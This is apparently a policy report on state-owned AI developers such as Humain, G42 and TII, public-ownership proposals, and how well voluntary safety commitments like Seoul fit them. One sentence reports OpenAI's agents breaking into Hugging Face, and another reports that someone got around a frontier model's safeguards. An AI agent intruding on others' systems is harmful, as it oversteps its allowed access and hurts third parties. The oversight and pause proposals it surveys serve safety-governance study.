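The Public Investment Fund publishes audited accounts, and for 2025 it did so on the London Stock Exchange. Readers can learn little about Humain from them because the fund combines the figures of all the companies it controls, including banks, mines and telephone networks. MEED's analysis of the accounts, *PIF’s 2025 results back 2026-30 strategy shift* (2026), breaks down the fund's revenue by industry but gives no figure for AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi PIF Operating Profit Doubles, Assets Hit $1.21 Trillion* describes the launch of Humain as a major step but does not report the company's profit or loss.

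The fund is so large that Humain's results could easily be too small to notice in its totals. Aramco's $2.6bn is about 0.2% of the fund's assets. The purchase gives a rough idea of Humain's value. If $2.6bn had bought the whole 49% at a fair price, the company would be worth about $5.3bn. The true figure should be higher because Aramco also contributed computing power and other assets. Aramco's accounts may eventually include its share of Humain's profit or loss. None of these figures would show how much Humain spends on testing models.

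Outsiders would learn more about Humain if it were listed on a stock market. Amin wants to list it in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, but the company has not set a firm timetable. Kurt Davis Jr, an adviser at Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that a listing would bring "audited disclosure", but warned that Humain would be listing with most of its building costs still ahead. A company listed in New York also has to describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Humain would then have a financial reason not to claim tests that it hadn't run. It could still say very little about biological risks if its lawyers decided that those risks didn't matter to the share price.

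The listing is partly a response to the fund's tighter finances. *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (Martin, 2026) reports that a cash squeeze and falling returns have led the fund to press the companies it created to rely less on state money. The fund's borrowing rose by 27% in 2025. In Kornai's terms, Humain's soft budget constraint is getting harder, which gives its managers more reason to avoid an expensive accident but less money for extra testing.

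Humain's budget may be softer than the fund suggests. Aramco's money comes from another part of the state, and so does some of the lending. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports financing deals worth $667m with Infra, a Saudi state infrastructure fund. Dewatripont and Maskin found that splitting a project's funding makes a rescue less likely, but in their model each of the two lenders cared only about its own profit. The Saudi government could tell its fund, its oil company and its infrastructure lender to rescue Humain together.

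### Humain's safety commitments

METR's December 2025 count of companies with published frameworks doesn't include Humain, which was seven months old at the time. Humain may have an internal policy or have published one since. The published American conditions on its chips, like those on G42's, don't mention tests of what a model can do.

Humain could still adopt the Seoul commitments, as other organisations have done since the summit. The commitments would only partly suit its business, because ALLaM is probably too far behind the leading models to count as frontier AI, and the most capable models in Humain's data centres may belong to customers. To address the larger risk from customers' models, Humain could promise to rent large amounts of computing power only to developers that publish safety frameworks and follow them. It might lose business as a result, and the Saudi state, which wants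 to export AI, may not welcome the condition.

### Why G42 published a framework and TII did not

TII is the more useful comparison with G42, because both developers are in Abu Dhabi, had wealthy owners, were subject to the same laws, and signed the same text on the same day. State control therefore neither prevented a framework nor guaranteed one. Abu Dhabi's leaders apparently didn't insist that both developers keep the promise, although the two report to different senior officials.

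| | G42 | TII | Humain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed in Seoul | Yes | Yes | Did not exist |
| On lists of published frameworks by early 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Foreign shareholders | Microsoft, Silver Lake | None | None directly |
| Main activity | AI services and data centres | Research | Data centres, cloud services and models |

Foreign partners are the most plausible explanation for why G42 had produced a safety framework and TII had not. Microsoft, which has its own framework, invested in G42 a month before the Seoul summit, and its president sits on G42's board. G42 also sells services, and a foreign bank or hospital may want to see a safety policy before signing a contract. People who download Falcon don't sign a contract with TII, so they have no similar opportunity to ask for one. But companies with foreign shareholders don't always produce a framework. Mistral, a private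 French company with American investors, was on the same list of overdue signatories as TII.

The effect of dependence on imported chips is harder to assess. G42 published its framework in February 2025, while it was trying to convince American officials that it was a reliable partner, and a safety policy was an easy way to look responsible. There is no public evidence that those officials asked for one. Humain won approval in November 2025 for as many chips as G42, without appearing on any list of published frameworks. That suggests a company can get the chips without a framework, though Humain was only six months old and had had much less time than G42 to write one.

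The task the state sets may explain TII's approach to safety better than its status as a research body does. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is also a state-backed research institution, yet it co-wrote a more detailed safety framework than any Chinese company had signed up to. TII's public statements mention both safety and sovereignty, but its best-known product is a model.

TII's easiest excuse would be that it is far from the frontier, since its recent models are small. The definition of "frontier AI" in the Seoul commitments partly supports this. But G42 was not at the frontier either, and Stelling and colleagues include frameworks from Cohere in Canada and Naver in South Korea, which also trail the leaders. TII also knew roughly how its models compared when it signed the commitments. A framework is less urgent for a developer behind the frontier, but it is also easier to comply with.

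The evidence therefore suggests that G42 published its framework because of its foreign business partners, perhaps combined with a wish to impress Washington, but three developers are too few to separate the two motives. Humain may soon provide a better test. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates told Hancock that G42 and Humain both want to stay within the American AI ecosystem, and that Humain is bringing in outside investors to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. If Humain publishes a framework before it has any foreign shareholders, access to chips will look like the stronger motive. If it gets the same access as G42 without publishing one, access to chips will look like a much weaker explanation.

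## Proposals for public ownership of AI developers

Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia set up state-controlled AI developers. In the United States the leading developers are private, but in 2026 politicians, writers and OpenAI proposed forms of public ownership ranging from a full takeover to a 5% shareholding. Only the shareholding is known to have been discussed with the White House, and on its own it would give the government almost no say over whether a company releases a dangerous model.

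### Five forms of public control

Under full nationalisation, the state takes over a company and can replace its managers. It can also stop or order any release.

A government-led project brings a country's most advanced AI work into one organisation, possibly without the state buying anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the president control the supply of essential materials and facilities. A president might use it to take so much of the country's computing power that no other developer could train a leading model, though lawyers dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

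In a public-private partnership, the company stays private and the government gets only what the two sides agree on, such as a chance to test each model before release. A minority stake normally carries votes in proportion to its size. A special veto share can let its holder block certain decisions without a large claim on the profits.

OpenAI already has a share of this last kind, but a non-profit holds it. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company's equity, but its control comes from a separate "Class N" share. That share gives it almost complete control over who sits on the board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions". The company's articles of incorporation don't define that phrase, so the foundation and the managers could disagree about whether it covers a particular launch.

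| Form | What the state owns | Say over safety decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full nationalisation | The company | Complete, including the power to order a release |
| Government-led project | Possibly nothing, but it directs the work | Complete, unless the law gives some of it to an independent board |
| Public-private partnership | Nothing | Whatever the agreement grants |
| Minority stake | Some of the shares | Little, unless it comes with a board seat or special rights |
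| Special veto share | One share with extra rights | A veto over the decisions it lists |

A government could ask for a share like the foundation's, with a veto limited to the release of models that cross a capability threshold. It would also need the right to see test results so that it could judge when to use the veto.

### Talks about an American government stake

In early June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan for the public to take 50% of AI companies such as OpenAI and put the shares in a public wealth fund. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then asked to meet Sanders. Altman rejected the 50% figure but supported the general idea. President Trump spoke of "a partnership with the American public".

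The Trump administration had already bought stakes in companies in other industries. It took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. It also took 15% of the rare-earth mining company MP Materials, which made the Defense Department that company's largest shareholder, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*.

OpenAI then suggested a 5% stake, worth about $42.6bn at the company's March valuation of $852bn. Tom's Hardware describes a plan in which every large American developer would give the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not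 Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported a few days later that Anthropic had held no such talks. The US government does not appear to have acquired a stake in any AI laboratory since then.

Even a 50% stake might not give the government authority over safety at OpenAI if the foundation kept its Class N share. But with any stake, the government would lose money if OpenAI's value fell, and Axios notes that officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would have a financial interest in the decision. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a fund with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3bn, and one with 50% would lose about $43bn. The government could absorb either loss, but one option is to put the shares in investment accounts belonging to American households, which would give voters a reason to resent the delay.

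Quartz reports a related worry that a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong incentive to rescue the company in a crisis and to regulate its safety leniently before then. The prospect of rescue would give the company a soft budget constraint even though the government doesn't control it. For safety alone, a small stake without special rights may be worse than no stake, because it gives officials a reason to want a model released but no new power to examine it.

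### The argument over nationalisation

In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig, of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued in The Business Times for nationalising parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) sets out their case and replies to it. Baig and Annett fear that criminals or terrorists could use advanced AI to attack power grids or design a lethal pathogen. States control nuclear technology because it can produce both electricity and bombs, and the two economists think AI may deserve similar treatment.

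Supporters of public ownership also object to a handful of companies gaining political power from systems that whole economies depend on. They think the public should share in the profits because public money paid for much of the early research and the public produced the training data.

Only some of the aims of public ownership require the state to own a developer. A tax or a fund of non-voting shares could pay the public a dividend. Public ownership would shift power from the companies to the government, which already has an army and a police force. Hastings-Woodhouse advises anyone running a government AI project to prepare for a coup attempt by a group inside it. The safety argument depends most on the state controlling the developer, and it is weaker if regulators could achieve the same result from outside.

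Khanna thinks the state could do better from outside, acting as a referee and setting up sandboxes where companies can test new tools. Replying to Baig and Annett's nuclear comparison, Khanna argues that inspectors can guard uranium because it is a physical substance, whereas AI models are code that people have already copied onto millions of laptops. Khanna also warns that nationalised laboratories might be safer but would very likely be slower and less capable. The case for nationalisation is strongest for the most advanced models, much weaker for chips and data centres, and weakest for the thousands of start-ups that build applications.

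The objection that models can be copied is right for models that are already public, but it applies to regulation as much as to public ownership, since neither a regulator nor an owner can recall published weights. It is weaker for future models, because training a leading model takes a vast number of chips in large buildings, which a state can find and guard. Inspecting a data centre would still be harder than inspecting a nuclear plant because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace.

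Khanna's prediction that state laboratories would be slower fits the low scores of Sberbank and China Mobile, though sanctions and chip shortages may explain part of the gap. Slower development could be good or bad, depending on how dangerous the next models are and whether rivals would slow down too. Someone who expects the present pace to cause a catastrophe would welcome the delay, as long as a less careful developer didn't take the lead. Khanna also writes partly about Singapore, which builds applications and depends on foreign investors, and which has little to gain from nationalisation because it has no frontier laboratory.

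In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes government ownership in any form, from "hard" nationalisation to "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that companies find out which ideas work by trying them in the market, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

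This is a good objection to the stakes under discussion in Washington, which would tempt officials to favour companies in which the government held shares. It is less convincing against a single project set up for safety, because its supporters want to stop companies from competing to build the most dangerous systems. Grouping a 5% dividend fund with a takeover also hides how little control the fund would give the government. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, was blunter than Thierer and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

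Support for nationalisation continued after the summer. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose that the United States take over both companies if investors lose faith in them. They argue that market incentives have corrupted the companies' founding missions, and that public owners could align the models with democratic values instead of profits. A takeover after a crash would be cheaper than one now, but the government would be buying companies that were short of money, and it might feel pressure to earn back what it had paid by selling more AI. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for nationalisation without waiting for a crash, arguing that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left to oligarchs.

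### State control without ownership

Governments can gain a good deal of control without buying shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes four stages through which the United States might tighten its hold on AI developers:

- visibility, where companies report on their models, computing clusters and accidents;
- conditional permission, where the government has a say over certain releases and users;
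- operational integration, where companies run secret projects for the state and give it priority;
- outright nationalisation, probably only after a crisis.

The United States has largely reached the first stage and shows signs of the second. An executive order in June 2026 rejected a licensing system but set up a voluntary 30-day period in which officials can test a new model before release. Although it owned no shares in Anthropic, the government also had access to the company's frontier model Fable 5 temporarily restricted, saying that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. It gave no specifics, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited.

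A drawback of that power is that officials, a cloud provider and the company seem to have improvised the decision, so outsiders cannot tell what standard they applied or whether they would apply it to a competitor. A special share or a licensing law would at least set out in advance who decides.

*The Cairo Review* expects US government control of AI developers to grow if a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, if officials learn about a major training run too late, if the armed forces come to depend on AI, or if China makes a breakthrough. The Pentagon has already clashed with Anthropic, which wanted to keep Claude out of mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The private company wanted tighter limits than the Pentagon did, so more state control does not necessarily mean more caution.

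In China, the government can steer private developers through model registration, procurement, Party channels and access to computing power, so it has less need to take them over. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who make the companies useful. *The Cairo Review* concludes that China may be further from formal nationalisation than many Americans assume, but closer than the United States to directing what its companies do. The Chinese government might consider stronger measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, or in a crisis over Taiwan, and would probably start with tighter licences and compulsory access. Zhipu's case shows that government steering makes companies safer only when officials ask for safety.

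The United States and China may also misread each other, which would add to the pressure to race. Chinese analysts see Anthropic's engineers working inside an American spy agency as proof that Washington controls its laboratories, and American analysts often regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised.

### Safety features for a government-led project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features intended to reduce the danger of a centralised US project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. The report takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. No such project exists, so the features are based on expert judgement, gathered in semi-structured interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, and on analogies with nuclear regulators, intelligence agencies,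 aviation and car factories.

Unlike private laboratories, a government project could set a single list of thresholds for pausing without the risk that a domestic competitor would ignore them. Competition from China would remain a concern, and an impatient president might be able to weaken some of the features much more easily than others. The last column of the table is an inference about what would happen under pressure to move faster.

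| Feature | How it works | Likely fate under pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information escalation | Regular reports on dangerous abilities, an emergency channel and protected dissent | Reports continue, but fewer people dissent |
| Pause protocols | Any worried technician can halt training, and set checkpoints need the board's approval | Short halts survive more easily than long ones |
| Board oversight | Technical experts have legal power to refuse training or internal use of a model | The board survives, but its membership may change |
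| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams check the safety work and estimate the chance of catastrophe | The teams survive, but their estimates may become more optimistic |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for crises | Survives, because the supporters of speed need it too |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with treaties | Survives, because it delays nothing |
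| Automated research plan | The board limits how far AI can speed up AI research | One of the first to go |

The pause rules differ between emergencies and checkpoints. In an emergency, a junior engineer can stop a training run at once. Keeping it stopped requires approval from increasingly senior people, so those who want to wait have to keep justifying the pause. At a checkpoint, such as the start of training or the first use of a model inside the project, development stops unless a supermajority of the board votes to continue. The technical team has to convince the board with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptably low.

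One model for the board is the American agency that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. If an AGI board followed the same rules and needed four votes to continue, two doubtful members could block a training run, and the president's party could never approve one alone. The board would also get its authority from Congress, whereas G42's oversight council gets its authority from the chief executive. A president could still nominate experts who think the danger is exaggerated, and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that AI has no agreed test of expertise like the one in nuclear safety.

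The greatest pressure would probably fall on the safety cases. Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model far more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project that followed the rules would probably have to pause. Someone would then tell the president that China was about to take the lead. Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. The proposal therefore separates the analysts who track rivals from the teams that build the models, because those teams might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

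The limit on automated research is vulnerable because it slows development the most. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review the work, so the proposal calls for a hard cap on how much AI can speed up development. A project founded to win a race would find it hard to give up that speed. Whistleblowers could reveal that managers had ignored the cap, but current American law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for an accident that has never happened. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

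### Sovereign funds as shareholders

Foreign governments have already become shareholders in the leading American developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, co-led OpenAI's $122bn funding round, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). This was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI. Semafor reports that MGX has also backed Anthropic and xAI, and that executives from Mubadala and G42 sit on its board.

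Anthropic has several state investors, which makes it a state-invested developer by the same definition that covers Zhipu. The Singaporean sovereign fund GIC co-led the company's Series H round in May, and MGX and Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, also took part (GIC, 2026). Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in three successive rounds, according to Zawya.

MGX's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are probably small. If OpenAI's $122bn round was the one that valued it at $852bn, all the investors in that round together bought at most about 14% of the company. Anthropic's $65bn Series H round valued it at $965bn, so the investors in that round together bought about 7%. MGX may hold more from earlier rounds.

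It isn't publicly known whether MGX has a board seat at OpenAI or a right to confidential information. Large investors in private companies often negotiate such rights, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board after Microsoft invested in the company. But the OpenAI Foundation's Class N share leaves other shareholders with little formal say over safety, whatever other rights they have negotiated. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public in October, and a special Class F share keeps its founders largely in charge. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission. A sovereign fund with ordinary shares would have less power than the founders, the employees or the trust.

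An investor without votes can still influence a company. OpenAI has repeatedly raised money from MGX, which could make its next investment conditional on published test results or on a faster launch. There is no public evidence that MGX has set either condition.

MGX's stakes in competing laboratories give it an unusual reason to favour caution. An investor with a stake in every laboratory loses little when one slows down, unlike the competing developers in Gan's model, because another laboratory may gain the customers. But the investor would lose on all its stakes if a catastrophe destroyed the whole market. MGX probably owns too little of each company to make it more cautious, and trying to do so could be risky under competition law.

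Giving MGX more information about safety tests could create a different danger. A detailed report on how well an OpenAI model can break into computer networks would be useful to Sheikh Tahnoun both as the UAE's national security adviser and as chairman of G42. OpenAI could reasonably tell such an investor whether a model had passed its tests, but share the methods and detailed results only with evaluators who have no stake in the company.

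## How well voluntary safety commitments fit state-owned developers

The policy archive AGORA classifies the Seoul commitments as applying mainly to the private sector, although G42 and TII signed them. A voluntary commitment works only if someone notices when a developer breaks it and can penalize the developer, for instance by cancelling a contract or selling shares. When a government owns the developer, the outsiders who should notice and object may work for that government. But private developers also have a poor record of keeping such commitments.

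### The Seoul commitments clause by clause

Each signatory to the commitments sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". At a private company, this brings in officials who normally have no stake in the launch, but a state-owned developer would be consulting its owner. The commitments define the home government only as the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters, so they don't distinguish the ministry that wants the model from the one that would have to deal with an epidemic. If Sberbank signed, for example, it could meet this clause by consulting Russia's finance ministry.

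State ownership could also lead to stricter thresholds. The thresholds should align with international agreements that the home government has joined, and Russia, China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have all joined the Biological Weapons Convention. A state may need a new law to apply that treaty to a private AI company, but it can simply instruct a company it owns to comply.

The promise to stop in the Seoul text depends on managers having the power to keep it. A signatory may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below its threshold. The chief executive of a state-owned developer can sign this in good faith and then be ordered by a minister to release the model. A private company's controlling shareholder could also overrule its managers, but doesn't write the law. The promise would be stronger if the ministry also signed it and agreed not to overrule a halt, but the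 text doesn't provide for owners to sign.

Almost any organisation can meet the clause on internal accountability, because it requires the developer to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" but does not require anyone in those roles to be independent. In a private company with many shareholders, a safety officer who loses an argument with the chief executive can at least go to a board that can replace the chief executive. China Mobile's board cannot do this, so the company could fill every role without giving anyone the power to refuse.

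The commitment to public transparency has exceptions for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. State secrecy isn't an exception, but a government could probably justify it under the first one, because almost any detail about a dangerous ability might help an attacker. Sberbank's usual reason for secrecy, the fear of new sanctions, doesn't clearly fit either exception. Under the commitment, developers should still share what they withhold with their home government, which for a state-owned developer is also its owner.

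The clause on outsiders is weak for every signatory. Developers only have to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so. Under the commitments, risk assessments should also consider test results from independent evaluators, home governments and bodies that those governments choose. A British government institute that tests Anthropic's models brings an outside view, but a ministry's laboratory that tests the ministry's own model doesn't unless its staff can report a bad result without losing their jobs. The signatories also promised to reward outsiders who find faults, which can work under any owner if researchers can safely report a fault in a national AI model.

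Most of these gaps arise because the text assumes the home government is separate from the developer. A revised version could have state-owned developers use a body that the owning ministry doesn't control, or an evaluator from another country, wherever a private company would turn to its government.

### A dangerous test result before a launch

A developer wholly owned by a technology ministry might have signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework. Suppose that in March its testers find that a new model can break into well-defended company networks without human help, which crosses the framework's cyber threshold. The minister has promised to launch the model in April and publish its weights. The developer could have filters and monitoring ready by then, but these work only on its own servers. Safeguards that might survive an open release would take until September.

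The testers report to a safety committee, which recommends waiting. On paper, the chief executive decides. In practice the chief executive calls the ministry, because the ministry controls the chief executive's job. The minister can then:

- wait until September;
- launch in April on the developer's own servers, and keep the weights private;
- raise the threshold so that the model no longer crosses it;
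- publish the weights in April as planned.

If the filters bring the risk below the threshold, launching on the developer's own servers is the best compromise, because the developer can meet the minister's date without breaking its promise. The ministry may be more tempted to raise the threshold. The commitments let signatories change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish the change and their reasons. The ministry could announce that the old threshold was out of date and argue that it had complied.

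Something similar may have happened at a private company. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds, and that the final version left them out. They don't establish why xAI removed them.

In the invented case, the testers, the committee, the chief executive and the minister know about the result. The country's cybersecurity agency knows only if someone tells it. The public and foreign governments probably don't know, and the developer can justify withholding the result by arguing, perhaps correctly, that publication would help attackers. At a private company, the home government would be the one outsider to learn of the problem. Researchers elsewhere can repeat the test only once the weights are public.

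The Seoul commitments contain no fines, no complaints procedure and no way to expel a signatory. The only penalties for breaking them are those that customers, investors and governments choose to impose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that waiting until September costs $30m and that exposure would cost a private developer $200m in lost contracts. The private developer is better off waiting if the chance of exposure is above 15%. If ministries provide 80% of a state-owned developer's sales and keep buying regardless, exposure costs it only $40m, and it is better off waiting only if the chance is above 75%. If avoiding the embarrassment of a delay is also worth more than $10m to the minister, waiting is the worse choice even when exposure is certain.

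How well a voluntary safety commitment restrains a state-owned developer depends on who its customers are. A state-owned developer that sells mostly to foreign banks and hospitals has as much to lose from breaking a commitment as a private one. G42 could lose even more if Washington treated a broken safety pledge as a reason to withhold chips, though Washington has given no sign that it would. Sberbank is already under heavy sanctions and has little foreign goodwill left to lose.

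Private companies rush tests too. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites company emails, seen by The New York Times, in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing of a model. The testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the emails reached a newspaper, and lawyers sued over the break-in. A Russian journalist with similar emails from Sberbank would take a much greater risk. This difference comes more from a country's courts and press than from who owns the developer. A state-owned company in Norway, for example, would also have to consider the risk of lawsuits and press exposure.

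### Who kept the promise to publish

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. By December 2025, twenty developers had signed (the original sixteen plus 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia), and METR counted twelve published frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues name six developers that broke the promise, whereas *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight. The difference is IBM and Samsung, which published documents that METR's index of frameworks describes as similar.

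| Signatories | Number | Published a framework | Published a similar document | Published neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American and Canadian | 12 | 10 | IBM | Inflection |
| South Korean | 2 | Naver | Samsung | |
| Chinese | 3 | | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| French | 1 | | | Mistral |
| Emirati | 2 | G42 | | TII |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The number of companies with a published framework had changed little, if at all, by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu still had no framework and told Mistral to publish a full one. It didn't grade 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax or TII, and some of them may have published one since Stelling and colleagues checked, so the total in June was between twelve and sixteen.

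These figures can't show whether state ownership matters. One of the two state-linked signatories published a framework, compared with eleven of the eighteen others. A random pick of two signatories from the twenty would have about a 51% chance of including one that had published and one that hadn't, and about a 15% chance of including two that hadn't. Even if neither G42 nor TII had published, that would have been weak evidence.

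Location seems to matter more. Ten of the twelve American and Canadian signatories published, but only two of the eight elsewhere did. A gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, although sorting twenty companies in enough ways will eventually produce a pattern like this. The North American group includes most of the frontier developers, which had more reason to expect questions about their models.

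Private companies also kept an earlier set of promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies, none of them state-owned, on pledges they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored at least 66%. The other ten scored 60% or less and averaged 41%.

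The Forum publishes technical reports that help companies comply, so membership may have raised the scores. The scores may also be higher because the Forum attracts companies that already have large safety teams. If the help matters, a state-owned developer that works alone starts at a disadvantage. G42 wrote its framework with two outside organisations, METR and SaferAI, which fits the explanation that outside help matters.

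### What the published frameworks leave out

A developer can publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18%, and eight of them scored 20% or less. A company that matched its best-scoring competitor on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

Independent oversight is especially weak. A company that copied the best answers on governance would score 75%, but the median score is 20%. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk is zero, and only Anthropic documents a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies score nothing for involving internal auditors. Many frameworks also leave unclear who makes the final decision or can veto a launch.

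A state-owned developer that copied a typical private framework would inherit these gaps, and it may need independent oversight more than a private company does. In the invented case, the minister would find it harder to hide the result if an internal auditor could report a skipped test to someone outside the ministry.

Most of the frameworks are also vague about major decisions, using phrases such as "may consider" even for a pause. All twelve score below 25% for defining how much risk the developer will accept, and none commits the developer to a process for finding dangers that nobody has listed yet. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so a company can relax its rules once a rival has released something equally dangerous. Under such a rule, a state-owned developer in Abu Dhabi could lower its standard after a careless launch by a company in California.

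Not every private framework contains the central Seoul promise to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. G42's framework has both, while Cohere's has neither. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases because competitors might not pause.

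The institute also wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It couldn't establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Safety staff at a private company may therefore be as powerless against their chief executive as safety staff at a state-owned developer are against a minister.

The frameworks scored low partly because the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues describe it as an aspiration. A careful company that publishes little would also score badly.

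### The pledges of 2026

AI developers backed three more sets of promises in the last months of 2026. None of the companies named in connection with them is state-owned, but two of the first sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments were linked to the Emirati state.

| Pledge | Companies named |
| --- | --- |
| White House commitments, September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
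| Paris Call, November | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Dumfries House Principles, December | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |

The White House commitments are an agreement between the American government and American companies, so there was little reason to invite a developer from Abu Dhabi or Moscow. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, hire independent auditors and have an independent board-level committee review progress reports. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

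According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the companies must have safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and compliance committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences for a company that misses these dates are unknown.

A government that owns its developer could turn the same promises into orders. The Saudi crown prince, who chairs Humain, could tell the company to appoint an auditor and such a committee by the end of January, and he could replace managers who missed the date. The White House has no such power over Anthropic. But the auditor might hesitate to report that a deadline set by the crown prince had led the company to skip a test.

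The Paris Call came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies. A day later, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI, a Japanese company, without explanation. Bahrain is the only Gulf state on either list. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and the United States are absent, as are Google and Meta.

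It is unclear whether the organisers invited any state-owned developers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that about 50 people took part in the talks, including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who also sits on G42's board. G42 didn't sign the declaration, but Canada's announcement describes it as open to new endorsements, so G42 could still join.

Parts of the Paris Call would suit state-owned developers better than the Seoul text does. Signatories commit to safety standards overseen by national authorities and to evaluation by independent third parties, and a ministry couldn't easily be both overseer and independent evaluator. Signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare a model from G42 with one from Mistral.

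Other parts of the declaration fit state-owned developers badly. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, but employees of a state-owned developer would be reporting it to its owner. Developers promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which doesn't cover copies of Falcon or GigaChat on other people's computers. The declaration acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, but developers are asked only to recognise the problem.

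The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, developed the Dumfries House Principles in confidential talks (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). They are named after the Scottish estate where King Charles met AI leaders in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that they call for AI to be safe, honest and transparent by design, and for humans to stay accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles also oppose unaccountable power over AI, which would apply to government ministers as well as chief executives.

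LaCasse calls the companies "signatories", but the Ditchley Foundation describes their staff only as contributors. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the document has no list of signatories. The foundation mentions unnamed "other major technology companies", so a state-owned developer could have contributed, although nothing suggests that one did. The principles aren't meant to be a system of regulation, so a developer that didn't take part has avoided very little.

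### Whether state-owned developers should sign

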